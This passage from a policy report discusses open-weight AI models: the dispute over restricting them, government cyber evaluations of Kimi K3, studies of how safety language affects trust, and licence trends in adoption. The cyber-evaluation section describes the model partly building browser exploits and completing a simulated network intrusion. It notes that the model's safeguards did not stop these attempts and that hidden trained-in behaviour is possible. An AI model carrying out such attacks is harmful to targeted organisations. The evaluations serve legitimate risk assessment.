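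Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) that the company has never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. He argues that publishing weights is irrelevant to that danger, because the worst model might be one a government trained in secret.

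His second fear is that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will behave dangerously. He thinks open weights may increase this risk, since nobody can monitor or withdraw them. But he points out that banning American businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't help, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the attackers. He proposes restricting China's access to advanced chips, stopping industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

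Amodei and the letter's signatories disagree most clearly about who benefits when everyone has a powerful model. In cybersecurity, a defender can use the same tool as an attacker to find a flaw and repair it. Amodei worries that biology is different because an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon with materials that are easy to buy, while a vaccine takes years to develop and distribute even in the best case. His example shows that the letter's claim can't hold for every danger. He accepts that it doesn't establish that any current open model gives attackers this ability, and he wants testing to determine whether one does.

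Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would gain if open models faced delays. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Hugging Face's business depends on developers sharing models. These interests are a reason to check the arguments carefully, but they don't make either side wrong.

Amodei's proposal also has a gap, which he partly acknowledges. Congress could require tests of American models, and perhaps of foreign models sold in the United States, but it couldn't stop a company in Beijing from publishing its model's weights online. He writes that testing would have to be global, and he hopes China would cooperate on biological weapons because doing so is in its own interest.

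In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees proposed a more limited version of the option Amodei had dismissed. They recommended barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models instead. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* reports that they called American companies' growing use of the Chinese models a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years.

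Amodei's objection only partly addresses the chairs' concerns. He was writing about attackers who use a model, while the chairs were worried about businesses that depend on one. A company that runs Chinese weights on its own server doesn't have to send data to the developer, but it could still face hidden behaviour planted during training, or find itself unable to switch. Testing might reveal the hidden behaviour, but it wouldn't help a company that can't switch, a problem that could arise with a supplier from any country.

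| Document | Main framing | What it recommends |
|---|---|---|
| NTIA report, 2024 | Evidence of added risk | Monitor open models, with no restrictions for now |
| Industry letter, July 2026 | Competition and access | Don't restrict open weights |
| Anthropic's reply, July 2026 | Security and testing | Test all highly capable models, restrict chips and stop large-scale distillation |
| House chairs' report, November 2026 | Security and national origin | Keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure |

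Ethical language isn't the main argument in any of them, and none relies much on what developers promise in licences or use policies. This is understandable, since a rule most people ignore would do little to reassure someone worried about bioweapons.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* notes that nobody has admitted to leading the campaign against open weights. Parts of the administration dislike open-weight models because China makes the best ones, but have not requested a full ban. Congress had passed no law on frontier models by early December 2026. The most concrete official response to Kimi K3 was to test it.

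### How two governments tested Kimi K3

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) evaluate models for their governments. They tested Kimi K3 together while Moonshot was offering it only as a hosted service, and published their results on 23 July 2026, four days before the weights came out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

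In the first test, called ExploitBench, the institutes gave the model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser, and asked it to build working attacks. Models earn credit for progress, from triggering the flaw to running any code the attacker chooses on the target's machine. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for the previous best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

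Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, which lets an attacker take over the target. The most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. Kimi K3's failure to reach this stage may matter more than its overall score when judging how dangerous it is, because a partial attack can still require an expert to finish it.

The second test was a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the 32 steps of the attack.

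| Result on the simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks | Not stated | 1 in 10 | 6 in 10 and 7 in 10 for the best two |

With one success in ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to over 40%, if the attempts were independent. But even one success shows that the model can do it. The institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended business networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company with competent security staff would be harder to attack.

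Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes tested the closed American models with their external safeguards switched off, which is the right way to compare ability, but ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. A weaker model that complies with a request might therefore be more useful to someone planning an attack than a stronger one whose provider blocks it.

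Under DeepSeek's rules, these results would put Kimi K3 in the middle tier for cyberattacks, where a release needs the ethics committee's approval. Moonshot published the weights on schedule, which raised the baseline for the next developer.

The institutes call the evaluation preliminary. They ran fewer tests than usual because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They warn that their estimate of its overall hacking ability is less certain because it uses only ExploitBench. They also tested the model as Moonshot supplied it. A group that fine-tuned the published weights for hacking might do better, so the results are closer to a minimum than a maximum.

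Even so, the two institutes published more about cyberattack risks than most Chinese developers do, and neither had a model to sell. A company choosing between Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 could use the figures immediately, but the institutes couldn't require Moonshot to act on them.

CAISI usually reports how far Chinese models are behind American ones. It estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, evaluated in April 2026, was about eight months behind the best models (CAISI, 2026). In another evaluation, CAISI judged Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading American models. Such a lag can make Chinese models seem less worrying. It is also a rough estimate of how long it takes before people can download abilities previously available only through a monitored service.

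### What officials reward

Nobody appears to have measured whether ethical or engineering language changes officials' decisions. The available evidence is limited to what officials have asked for, preferred or penalised, and many of these decisions had causes other than the language used.

PEReN, a French government centre of expertise on digital regulation, has said it prefers licences that bar unethical use. This is the clearest case of an official body favouring ethical terms, but PEReN's view is technical advice, and following it gives a developer no legal exemption. The European Commission tolerates some restrictions on conduct in an open licence but gives developers no extra benefit for including them.

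Officials have asked for tests much more often. The EU requires evaluations of the most powerful models, California requires large developers to report their assessments, and the British and American institutes run tests themselves. Along with their safety questions, Virkkunen's staff sent guidance on how an outside evaluation should work. Amodei describes mandatory testing as close to a consensus. That is optimistic, because dozens of companies signed a letter whose main request was that Washington not restrict open weights.

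Developers can't satisfy regulators' demands just by describing their safety measures in technical terms. Meta describes its release criteria this way, but its refusal to sign the EU's Code of Practice has led EU regulators to ask more questions about whether its measures comply with the law. Regulators who have the power to see test records have little reason to settle for a summary.

Being candid about risks may not help a developer much with regulators. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that Virkkunen, when asked about AI companies that warn of human extinction, suggested that such statements could be marketing. She added that a company shouldn't put a system it considers very dangerous on the market. That is a reasonable position for a regulator, but it might lead a developer's lawyers to advise leaving the worst test results out of the model card. Requiring every developer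 to report the same tests would reduce that temptation.

In Washington, a developer's nationality can outweigh anything it publishes. The House chairs' recommendation would apply to a Chinese model whether or not it had independent test results and a long list of forbidden uses. DeepSeek's new policy might reassure individual customers, but the recommendation would still apply to its models. Virkkunen also wants Europe to build its own models so that it doesn't depend on Chinese or American ones, though her office has questioned companies from both countries under the same law.

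Amazon and Moonshot set nearly the same rule for large companies that sell access to Amazon's or Moonshot's models. Because of that rule, both developers would probably lose the EU's open-source exemption. The US House committee chairs would exclude only Moonshot's model from federal contract work.

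## Effects on user trust

Officials can demand a developer's test records, but most people who use a product built on an open-weight model never even see the model card. A customer using an insurer's assistant built on Harrow-1 mainly has to trust the insurer, whose engineers could have read Harrow's documents. Researchers have studied customers like this one far more than they have studied engineers who build products on these models.

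Researchers have tested how people respond to certification labels, warnings and descriptions of AI. But apparently no experiment has compared how ethical and engineering versions of an open-weight developer's safety commitments affect people's trust, so all the evidence on this question comes from related research.

### Trust in a model's morals and in its performance

*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a system's actual trustworthiness from how trustworthy people think it is, how willing they are to rely on it, and whether they do rely on it. These often differ, and people can distrust a system that deserves trust or trust one that doesn't. In one cross-cultural study the paper cites, people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but advice from either changed their judgements by about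 the same amount.

More trust is therefore not always better. Everett and colleagues warn that developers could misuse "trustworthy AI" badges much as companies misuse green labels, and want people to trust a system as much as it deserves. By that standard, a good description of Harrow-1 would make people trust the original more than the compressed copy, which refuses fewer requests. Most of the experiments below can't test whether participants' trust was deserved, because the systems they judged were fictional and had no real level of safety.

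Everett and colleagues also distinguish performance trust, the belief that a system works reliably, from moral trust, the belief that it is ethical and sincere. One would expect ethical descriptions of safety to raise moral trust and engineering descriptions to raise performance trust. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) suggests a similar division, linking principles such as privacy and fairness to a feeling that the developer shares the user's values, and accountability, safety and transparency to more rational trust. On that account, a developer that describes safety only through its values may be giving readers the wrong kind of reason to trust it.

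Whether performance or morality matters more to user trust probably depends on the product. In a preprint that Everett and colleagues cite, performance was the stronger indicator of overall trust for Google Maps, and morality was the stronger indicator for autonomous killer drones. An insurance assistant is presumably more like Google Maps in this respect.

Developers also start with little consumer trust. NIM's *transparency without trust*, a consumer survey on AI in marketing, found that 21% of respondents trusted AI companies and their promises.

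### A history of AI, a technical text and a recipe

*The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI* (Guidi, Reina and colleagues, 2025) compared what it called human-centred and technical descriptions of AI. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and recruited 280 Italians online. Each participant read one of three texts of similar length: a human-centred history of AI, a technical description of how well AI performs on language and reasoning tasks, or a recipe for tiramisu.

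Participants then imagined using AI in six situations, two each in medicine, insurance and personal relationships. In each area, one situation involved a recommendation and the other involved generated content. Participants used seven-point scales to rate their trust in the AI, their willingness to comply with it, and how likely they were to recommend it or tell others they had used it.

Neither text about AI raised trust above the level in the recipe group. Willingness to comply averaged 4.51 after the technical text, 4.25 after the human-centred one and 4.30 after the recipe. The gap between the first two had a p-value of .097, so a gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten if the texts had the same effect. With four outcomes tested, one p-value this low is not surprising.

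Guidi and colleagues had expected the technical text to help most in insurance and the human-centred one to help most in medicine and relationships. They found no sign of either effect, though they acknowledge that the sample may have been too small to detect them. The situation affected trust far more than the text did. People trusted AI most in insurance, somewhat less in medicine and least in relationships.

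Participants also found the technical text harder to follow, rating its comprehensibility at 3.22 out of 5, compared with 4.18 for the history and 4.58 for the recipe. They found it less interesting than either. If technical content raises trust and difficult writing lowers it, the two effects could have cancelled out. The same could happen when a developer fills a model card with refusal rates.

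The experiment's biggest limitation for open-weight developers is that both texts described AI in general and neither made a safety commitment. The result is decent evidence that a page of background reading does little to increase trust in a particular application, but it doesn't show that a promise about that application would also fail.

### Risk, progress and machine-like wording

A candid model card has to describe risks, which could put readers off. *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports two preregistered German experiments on a similar question. In the first, 862 people read a news article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors. The article emphasised either progress or risk, and it described the chatbot in human-like terms (warm, empathetic), machine-like terms (precise, objective)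 or neither.

The researchers report that progress framing raised trust by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.17 to 0.69. But that figure applies only to articles with neither kind of wording. Adding up their coefficients gives the difference in trust between each version and the plain risk article, for a reader of average AI competence:

| Description of the chatbot | Risk article | Progress article |
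|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | +0.43 |
| Human-like | +0.28 | +0.31 |
| Machine-like | +0.48 | +0.43 |

Only people who read the plain risk article trusted AI less. People who read about risks alongside machine-like wording trusted AI about as much as people who read about progress. This is mildly encouraging for a developer who wants to report dangers in precise language. However, the article with that wording described the chatbot as precise without giving evidence, so the higher trust may have come from the praise.

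One weakness in the data is that nearly three-quarters of the sample gave identical answers throughout more than one block of questions. The researchers had planned to exclude these participants, but relaxed the rule before analysing the results because it would have removed so many.

In the second experiment, 868 people read an article about AI and labour shortages, framed around either progress or risk, then chatted with a bot about a different subject. This time, the article's framing made almost no direct difference to trust (0.11 points, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.32). Giving the bot a human name, a portrait and a warm tone made people feel more connected to it but didn't make them trust it more. The topics differed between the experiments, so the comparison is imperfect, but the results fit the idea that people pay less attention to what they have read once they can use the product.

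An earlier study also found that human-like wording had little effect. *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) asked 954 people to choose between pairs of fictional products, one described as if it could think or act like a person and the other described plainly. When asked which they would trust for their own use, participants picked the product with the human-like description in 2,544 of 4,985 choices (51%). They had to choose one even if they distrusted both.

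### Labels, certificates and proofs

*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski et al., 2025) came closer to comparing a statement about standards with a technical guarantee. In this preregistered experiment, 520 people in Germany imagined inheriting €100,000 and decided how much to let an adviser invest. A quarter had a human adviser, and the rest had one of three AI advisers. The first came with no assurance. The second had been certified by TÜV, a well-known German testing organisation, as meeting the necessary standards and following appropriate processes. The third came with a mathematical proof that it worked correctly.

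| AI adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assurance | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| Certificate | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| Proof | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |

The differences in trust and investment were not statistically significant. Tausch and colleagues see the higher median investment among people shown the proof as a hint that assurance affects behaviour without affecting stated trust. The hint is weak because people favoured round sums such as €50,000 and €80,000, so a few different answers can move the median a long way. The proof did make people feel they understood the adviser better.

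Participants then learned how the investment had done after five imaginary years. This single outcome affected their trust in the adviser much more than a mathematical proof did, even though it was partly due to luck and the text also gave market conditions as a reason for it. Those told of a 10% annual gain trusted the adviser 1.25 standard deviations more than those told of a 3% annual loss.

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment in which seals generally didn't affect trust in an AI system, though trust rose among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. Participants wanted verification most, even though verification seals were the ones they understood least.

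de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, got a very different result. Their participants imagined applying for a job through an AI system that screens candidates, with or without a "trustworthy AI" label. The researchers measured cognitive trust, which concerns competence, and affective trust, which concerns care and integrity. These roughly match performance and moral trust.

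| Study and label | Cognitive trust (1 to 7) | Affective trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (128 people), simple label | +0.95 | +0.84 |
| Study 2 (232 people), simple label | +2.06 | +1.53 |
| Study 2, label listing seven EU requirements | +2.63 | +1.97 |

These effects are large, but their true size is very uncertain. The same simple label, for the same fictional hiring system, worked about twice as well in the second study as in the first, and both samples came from social media and direct messages. The longer label also gave people more to read, so its advantage may have come from the detail rather than the principles.

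The label experiments may have produced different results because participants started with different opinions of the systems. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) describes a theory that labels help most when a system seems moderately trustworthy, and less at either extreme. Tausch and colleagues also told participants what each assurance did not guarantee, which may have made the labels less persuasive.

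A developer with poor results can keep more of its users' trust by not publishing them. Pfeuffer (2025), in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, asked 102 people to rate their trust in a smart fridge and a voice assistant, first with no label and then with labels showing low, intermediate or high data security and privacy. Trust rose with the grade, and people trusted the unlabelled products about as much as those with the intermediate grade.

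That advantage may shrink as competitors start publishing. In a third study, of 846 people mostly living in the UK, de Almeida and colleagues found that seeing a labelled system first reduced people's trust in an unlabelled one.

### A warning that changed opinions but not decisions

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when users are warned about a model's known weakness while they are using it. In a preregistered experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. One group saw no banner, and a second saw a banner saying only that the chatbot was AI. A third group saw a warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth saw the same warning with an added statement that this can harm relationships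 and well-being.

The AI notice had no detectable effect. The two stronger warnings each had small effects, lowering moral trust by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations and performance trust by 0.11. But people who saw these warnings were still about as convinced that they were in the right, and no more willing to repair the relationship. A small benefit is still possible, because the confidence intervals for feeling in the right include reductions of up to about 0.2 standard deviations.

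Readers don't seem to separate trust in a system's competence from trust in its good intentions as neatly as one might expect. The warning described a technical failure mode, yet it lowered trust in the system's good intentions at least as much as trust in its competence. In de Almeida and colleagues' second study, a list of principles raised trust in the system's competence more than trust in its good intentions.

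### From these experiments to open-weight models

All these participants had the relevant text close by when they judged a product. A company that builds a product on an open-weight model controls that text, so the results on labels and warnings apply more to the insurer than to Harrow. Customers who see the name "Kimi K3" in a product still don't learn from it what Moonshot promised about the model.

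The effect of good and bad outcomes probably carries over best, because it doesn't depend on who wrote the text. This effect could be unfair to Harrow, because if customers know the model's name, a dangerous answer from the volunteer's compressed copy may damage trust in every version.

Findings about certification labels apply poorly to open-weight models because a certificate describes one version of a system, and popular open-weight models are normally altered after release. None of the label experiments tested how people judge a certificate after someone has altered the product.

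There is hardly any evidence on downstream developers. Tausch and colleagues suggest testing professionals who buy AI advisers for banks, since they may understand the value of a proof. Engineers, unlike customers, can also rerun Harrow's refusal test. But even among ordinary users, findings on how expertise affects trust are mixed. Guidi and colleagues found that people with greater awareness of AI trusted it slightly less, while Silva Luna and colleagues found that people with higher "AI competence" trusted it considerably more. The second measure included positive attitudes towards AI, which may explain much of the difference.

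### A direct test

A direct experiment could give customers the Harrow-1 claims assistant after an imaginary storm. Before starting, each person would see one of four notices: the insurer's name alone, the name with an ethical statement, the name with an engineering statement, or the name with both. The statements would concern the same danger:

> At Harrow, we believe no assistant should put people at risk. We take responsibility for building Harrow-1 carefully, and we forbid companies to use it in ways that could injure anyone.

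> Harrow tested the original Harrow-1 model, not modified copies, with 100 questions about dangerous situations at home. The model gave safe advice in 96 cases.

The researchers would first adjust the two statements until readers found them equally long and easy to understand, to avoid the problem in Guidi and colleagues' study. Half the participants would then get an assistant that matched the test result, and half one that gave bad advice much more often, as a compressed copy might.

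Afterwards, participants would rate their moral and performance trust separately, as in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment. The researchers would also record whether each person followed the assistant's advice, for example about switching the power back on, or opened an official safety guide first. A useful notice would lead people to check the worse assistant more often. If the notice made people check both assistants less, it would have raised trust without making anyone safer.

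A study would need about 1,400 people to have the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 standard deviations from either statement. It would need about 5,600 to detect an equally large difference between a statement's effect with the good assistant and its effect with the bad one.

A second version would ask engineers to build the assistant themselves, using model cards written in the same four ways. The researchers would record whether the engineers ran their own safety test, added a filter, or noticed that they had downloaded a compressed copy. Engineers' time is expensive, and a study with 200 of them could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, which is larger than any effect the warnings had in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment.

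## Effects on commercial adoption

An engineer usually can't add a model to her company's product on her own authority. Lawyers have to accept the licence, security staff the risks, and a manager the cost. The developer's safety language most clearly affects the lawyers' decision, and it can make them less likely to approve the model.

### How a company approves a model

Cooley's August 2026 guide for businesses starts with the licence. Cooley tells companies to check whether the terms allow their planned use, including fine-tuning and redistribution, and whether they limit the number of users or ban training a competing model. An internal tool may carry different obligations from a customer product, so companies may need to repeat the review when their plans change.

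Suppose a travel insurer wants a model to summarise the hospital reports that customers attach to claims. An MIT licence would give the insurer's lawyer very little to check, but BigScience's licence bans using the model to interpret medical results. A summary for a claims handler may or may not count as interpretation, and the lawyer is unlikely to find a court decision that settles it. She could ask the developer for an exception, but choosing another model is easier.

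Red Hat's Richard Fontana, who considers custom licences a legal risk, told TechTarget that their use restrictions "may be well intended in some cases but are difficult to interpret". Red Hat sells open-source software, so he has an interest in favouring standard licences, but TechTarget similarly advises companies to separate recognised licences from custom ones and send every custom licence to a lawyer. A use restriction therefore takes time to review even at companies that would never do what it forbids.

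Cooley warns that a company running its own copy of an open-weight model becomes responsible for access controls, monitoring, content filters and fixing vulnerabilities. It also advises the company to find out who owns the developer, where the developer trained the model, and whether export controls apply. Cooley would include foreign origin in the ordinary checks but wouldn't treat it as a reason to reject a model.

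Engineering documentation, such as Harrow's refusal rates, should help with this review, but Cooley's seven-item checklist doesn't include reading the developer's safety test results. A company can apparently complete a careful legal review without opening the model card. The checklist is for lawyers, however, and security teams may well have their own.

The engineers also compare price and performance, probably before the lawyers see anything. In Interconnects' *Gemma 4 and what makes an open model succeed*, Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, lists five things he would assess: performance for the model's size, country of origin, licence, how well common software supports the model at release, and how easily people can fine-tune it. He expects a model that needs legal approval to spread more slowly at mid-sized and large companies. The list covers safety commitments only where they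 appear in the licence. Lambert has worked on OLMo, a competing open model, and he draws on experience and gives no measurements of how much each factor matters.

### Counting models and counting downloads

If use restrictions deter companies, models that have them might become less popular. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) examined 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. It used the site's internal records, counted at most one download of a model per person per day, and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads. Annotators recorded the licences and other details of 2,875 of the most popular models, which accounted for about half of all downloads.

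Figures from Longpre and colleagues show no move towards licences with use restrictions since 2023. Models with acceptable use policies fell from 14.5% of downloads in 2023 to 9.7% in 2024 and stayed at 9.7% in 2025, while models with open-use licences had 54.1% in 2023 and 55.1% in 2025. These figures don't fit well with a chart caption in which they write that licences allowing open use are declining and that licences with acceptable use policies are mainly replacing them. The caption may describe the whole period from 2020, when use restrictions were still rare.

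The clearer trend is towards less documentation. Models with no documented licence rose from 17.3% of downloads in the years up to 2022 to 31.2% in 2025. Over the same period, models whose training data was both disclosed and available fell from 79.3% to 39.8%. People evidently kept downloading models as developers disclosed less, perhaps because they didn't mind or because the models they wanted came from companies that keep their data private.

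Longpre and colleagues also found that only 3.6% of downloads in 2025 were of models that required people to accept conditions or share information first. Very few downloads therefore involve clicking to accept terms, which could bind the user by contract.

The analyst firm RedMonk's *License Distribution on Hugging Face*, from May 2026, counts models instead of downloads and covers about 2.9 million of them. Almost 70% had no licence. Apache 2.0 was the most common licence, with about 2.5 times as many models as MIT, and the OpenRAIL family came third. Toscano's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* found a similar pattern in a much smaller sample. Of about 20,000 models that came up in searches for "open" or "open source", nearly 60% had no licence and about 23% used Apache 2.0.

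| Count | Open licence | Use restrictions | No licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues, downloads in 2025 | 55.1% | 9.7% | 31.2% |
| McDuff and colleagues, models in 2025 | 23% | 5% | 62% |
| RedMonk, models in 2026 | Over 20% | Share not stated | Almost 70% |

Counting models and counting downloads can give very different results for the same site. If people download one model with a use policy a million times, and 99 Apache-licensed models 100 times each, Apache has 99% of the models but about 1% of the downloads. On Hugging Face, around two-thirds of models have no licence, but they account for under a third of downloads because many are obscure uploads. Models with use restrictions make up about twice as large a share of downloads as of models, probably because popular families such as Llama had these restrictions. The studies define their categories differently, so smaller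 gaps in the table don't mean much.

Downloads are also a poor measure of commercial use. A bank might download a model once and use it to serve a million customers, while a student might download ten models and delete them all. Half of the downloads in 2025 were of models with at most about 406 million parameters, far smaller than Kimi K3. Over 22% of recent downloads came from groups that repackage other developers' models, so a company that reads the download page may not be reading what the original developer wrote.

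### DeepSeek and Google drop their use restrictions

Two well-known developers have switched from a licence with use restrictions to a permissive one. One of them, DeepSeek, had adapted its earlier model licence from OpenRAIL. Developers asked so many questions about that licence that DeepSeek published a guide to it. In the guide, DeepSeek explained that they could use the models commercially without paying or registering, but that anyone distributing a modified version had to keep at least the same use restrictions.

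In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence. DeepSeek said in its announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*, that non-standard licences "may increase the cognitive burden on developers". It also advertised free commercial use with no application, which its users already had. The change mainly freed users from following a list of forbidden uses and from having to pass that list on, and DeepSeek didn't discuss what this meant for safety. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), DeepSeek also moved V3 to the MIT licence in March 2025, with an updated version released without an announcement.

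Among models created in the year to August 2025, R1 had the most downloads in Longpre and colleagues' data, with 2.8% of the total. V3, the model R1 is built on, came out a few weeks earlier under the old licence and had 1.0%. Any effect of the new licence on this difference would be impossible to isolate, because R1 was also far better at reasoning and its release received so much publicity. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) recounts that the release contributed to the largest one-day loss by any company in US stock market history, at the chip maker Nvidia.

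Google's change of position is more striking because it had defended its restrictions as a safety measure. When Google launched Gemma in 2024, one of its vice presidents told Fortune (2024) that extensive licence terms would prohibit programmers from using the model for nefarious purposes. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, like BigScience's licence, required anyone who redistributed the model to pass on the restrictions.

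In April 2026 Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0. Its announcement, *Gemma 4* (2026), promises that developers can now build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service". Two years earlier, Google had advertised its restrictions. It doesn't explain in the announcement why the uses it once prohibited no longer need a ban.

Gemma 4 had about 2 million downloads in its first week, according to Latent Space (2026), compared with 6.7 million for Gemma 3 in the previous year. That is roughly 15 times Gemma 3's average weekly rate, but launch weeks are usually busier than average, so the fair comparison would be with Gemma 3's first week. The totals also vary widely by source. Google reports more than 400 million downloads of earlier Gemma models, many times Latent Space's combined figures for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3.

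The models differ in much more than their licences. Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* reports that Gemma 4 scored far better than Gemma 3 on benchmarks. Lambert predicted that the new licence would "massively boost adoption", but wrote in the same article that Gemma 4's success would depend entirely on ease of use. In a later essay for Interconnects, he noted that gpt-oss, Nemotron 3 and Gemma 4 had all become popular, and that all three had good benchmark results, an American developer and a permissive licence. Because the models share all these advantages, we can't tell from their popularity which one mattered.

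The research institute Ai2 released the OLMo model and code under Apache 2.0 from the start and used its own custom licence only for the training data, as Willison noted at the time, so OLMo isn't a comparable case.

NVIDIA has also replaced its custom wording with OpenMDW. The Linux Foundation's Michael Dolan told TechTarget that he thinks NVIDIA wanted a simple licence so that it wouldn't have to answer questions from everyone using its models. DeepSeek and Google gave much the same reason. Developers hear from their users, so this is decent evidence that custom licences cause difficulties for users. But a company might also give this reason because it no longer wants responsibility for rules it never enforced.

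A custom licence doesn't stop every business from adopting a model. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Harvey, which sells AI software to lawyers, built its Tenet model on Kimi K3. But K3's licence mostly sets commercial terms, and its only restriction on use is that users must obey the law. Harvey's choice therefore shows that a company may accept unfamiliar commercial terms, but not how it would have reacted to a long list of prohibited uses.

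A cleaner test would follow a model whose developer changed the licence but not the weights. Researchers could compare its weekly downloads before and after the change with those of similar models whose licences stayed the same. Longpre and colleagues have published weekly download records that would allow this comparison for models released up to mid-2025. DeepSeek may soon provide a test case if it brings back use restrictions to match its risk policy.

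No study appears to have isolated the effect of ethical versus engineering language on whether companies adopt a model. Removing a use restriction wouldn't isolate it, because that changes what people may do as well as how the developer talks about safety, and either could affect adoption. A hosting site could test the effect of language by showing half of its visitors a summary of a model's forbidden uses and the other half a summary of its test results, while keeping the licence and model file the same. It would then need to find out which visitors used the model in a product.

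### What buyers say

Surveys of buyers provide only limited evidence. In 2025 McKinsey, the Mozilla Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation found that 76% of respondents expected their organisations to use more open-source AI over the next several years (The Innovator's *Focus On AI*). Mozilla campaigns for open AI, which is a reason for some caution about that figure. McKinsey advises choosing open models for transparency, low cost or deep customisation, and proprietary ones when speed or managed security matters more, according to Dataconomy's *Open source AI tools are quietly winning in the enterprise* (2025).

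The venture capital firm a16z surveyed chief information officers and found less enthusiasm for open-weight models. More than a third of the companies preferred proprietary models, and that preference was growing, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*. The executives cited faster improvement, a lack of in-house AI staff and concerns about data security. They also said they trusted companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic much more than two years earlier. a16z invests in AI companies, including Harvey, so its survey warrants some caution too.

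Data security is the only one of those reasons related to safety, and it concerns the buyer's own information, not whether a model refuses dangerous requests. A developer could publish excellent results from biological weapons safety tests without addressing what the buyer cares about most. Open weights have a data security advantage that doesn't depend on the developer's promises, because a company running its own copy doesn't have to send its data to anyone.

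*Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) studied people who run models themselves, using discussions on the online forum r/LocalLLaMA from March 2023 to January 2025. Members wanted privacy, low running costs and a model that wouldn't change without warning. Unannounced updates to a hosted model had broken one member's work, and another needed to keep therapy patients' data private. Members also complained about difficult installation and weaker performance, especially in languages other than English.

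Forum members were often hostile to developers' safety measures. They called the filters on proprietary models paternalistic, and one compared a model limited for safety to "a dull knife that can't cut". Many preferred "uncensored" versions. For these users, a prominent safety commitment could make a model less attractive. But members were relaxed about commercial restrictions, because few of them expected to earn enough for the limits to apply. The forum includes people who build systems for businesses, but it is mainly a community of enthusiasts, and its members had already chosen open models. Managers at an insurance company, for example, would probably view safety limits differently.

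### Why businesses use sparsely documented Chinese models

Chinese developers publish few safety results for their models, but the models are widely downloaded. *The ATOM Report* (2026) finds that Chinese open models passed American ones in cumulative downloads by August 2025 and led by more than 400 million downloads in March 2026.

Use by American businesses is much lower. Ramp, a company that handles business expenses, tracks payments to model-serving platforms, which offer many open and Chinese models. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* reports that 5.8% of businesses that spent money on AI paid for such a platform in June 2026, up from 4.5% in January. Of those businesses, 96.4% also used OpenAI or Anthropic. Kharazian gives a later figure of 6.4% in *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* and says that actual use of open models is probably lower, because the platforms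 also sell access to closed models. But Ramp's measure leaves out companies that download a model and run it on their own machines.

Measures of open-weight adoption differ greatly depending on whether they count text processed or companies. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that open-weight models handled 29% of the tokens passing through Vercel's AI Gateway in June 2026, up from 11% in April. Vercel sells this service, and its customers are mostly software developers. A few heavy users can also account for much of the text. In Ramp's data, the median business using a model-serving platform spent $248 per employee on AI in June, about 23 times as much as the median business that spends on AI.

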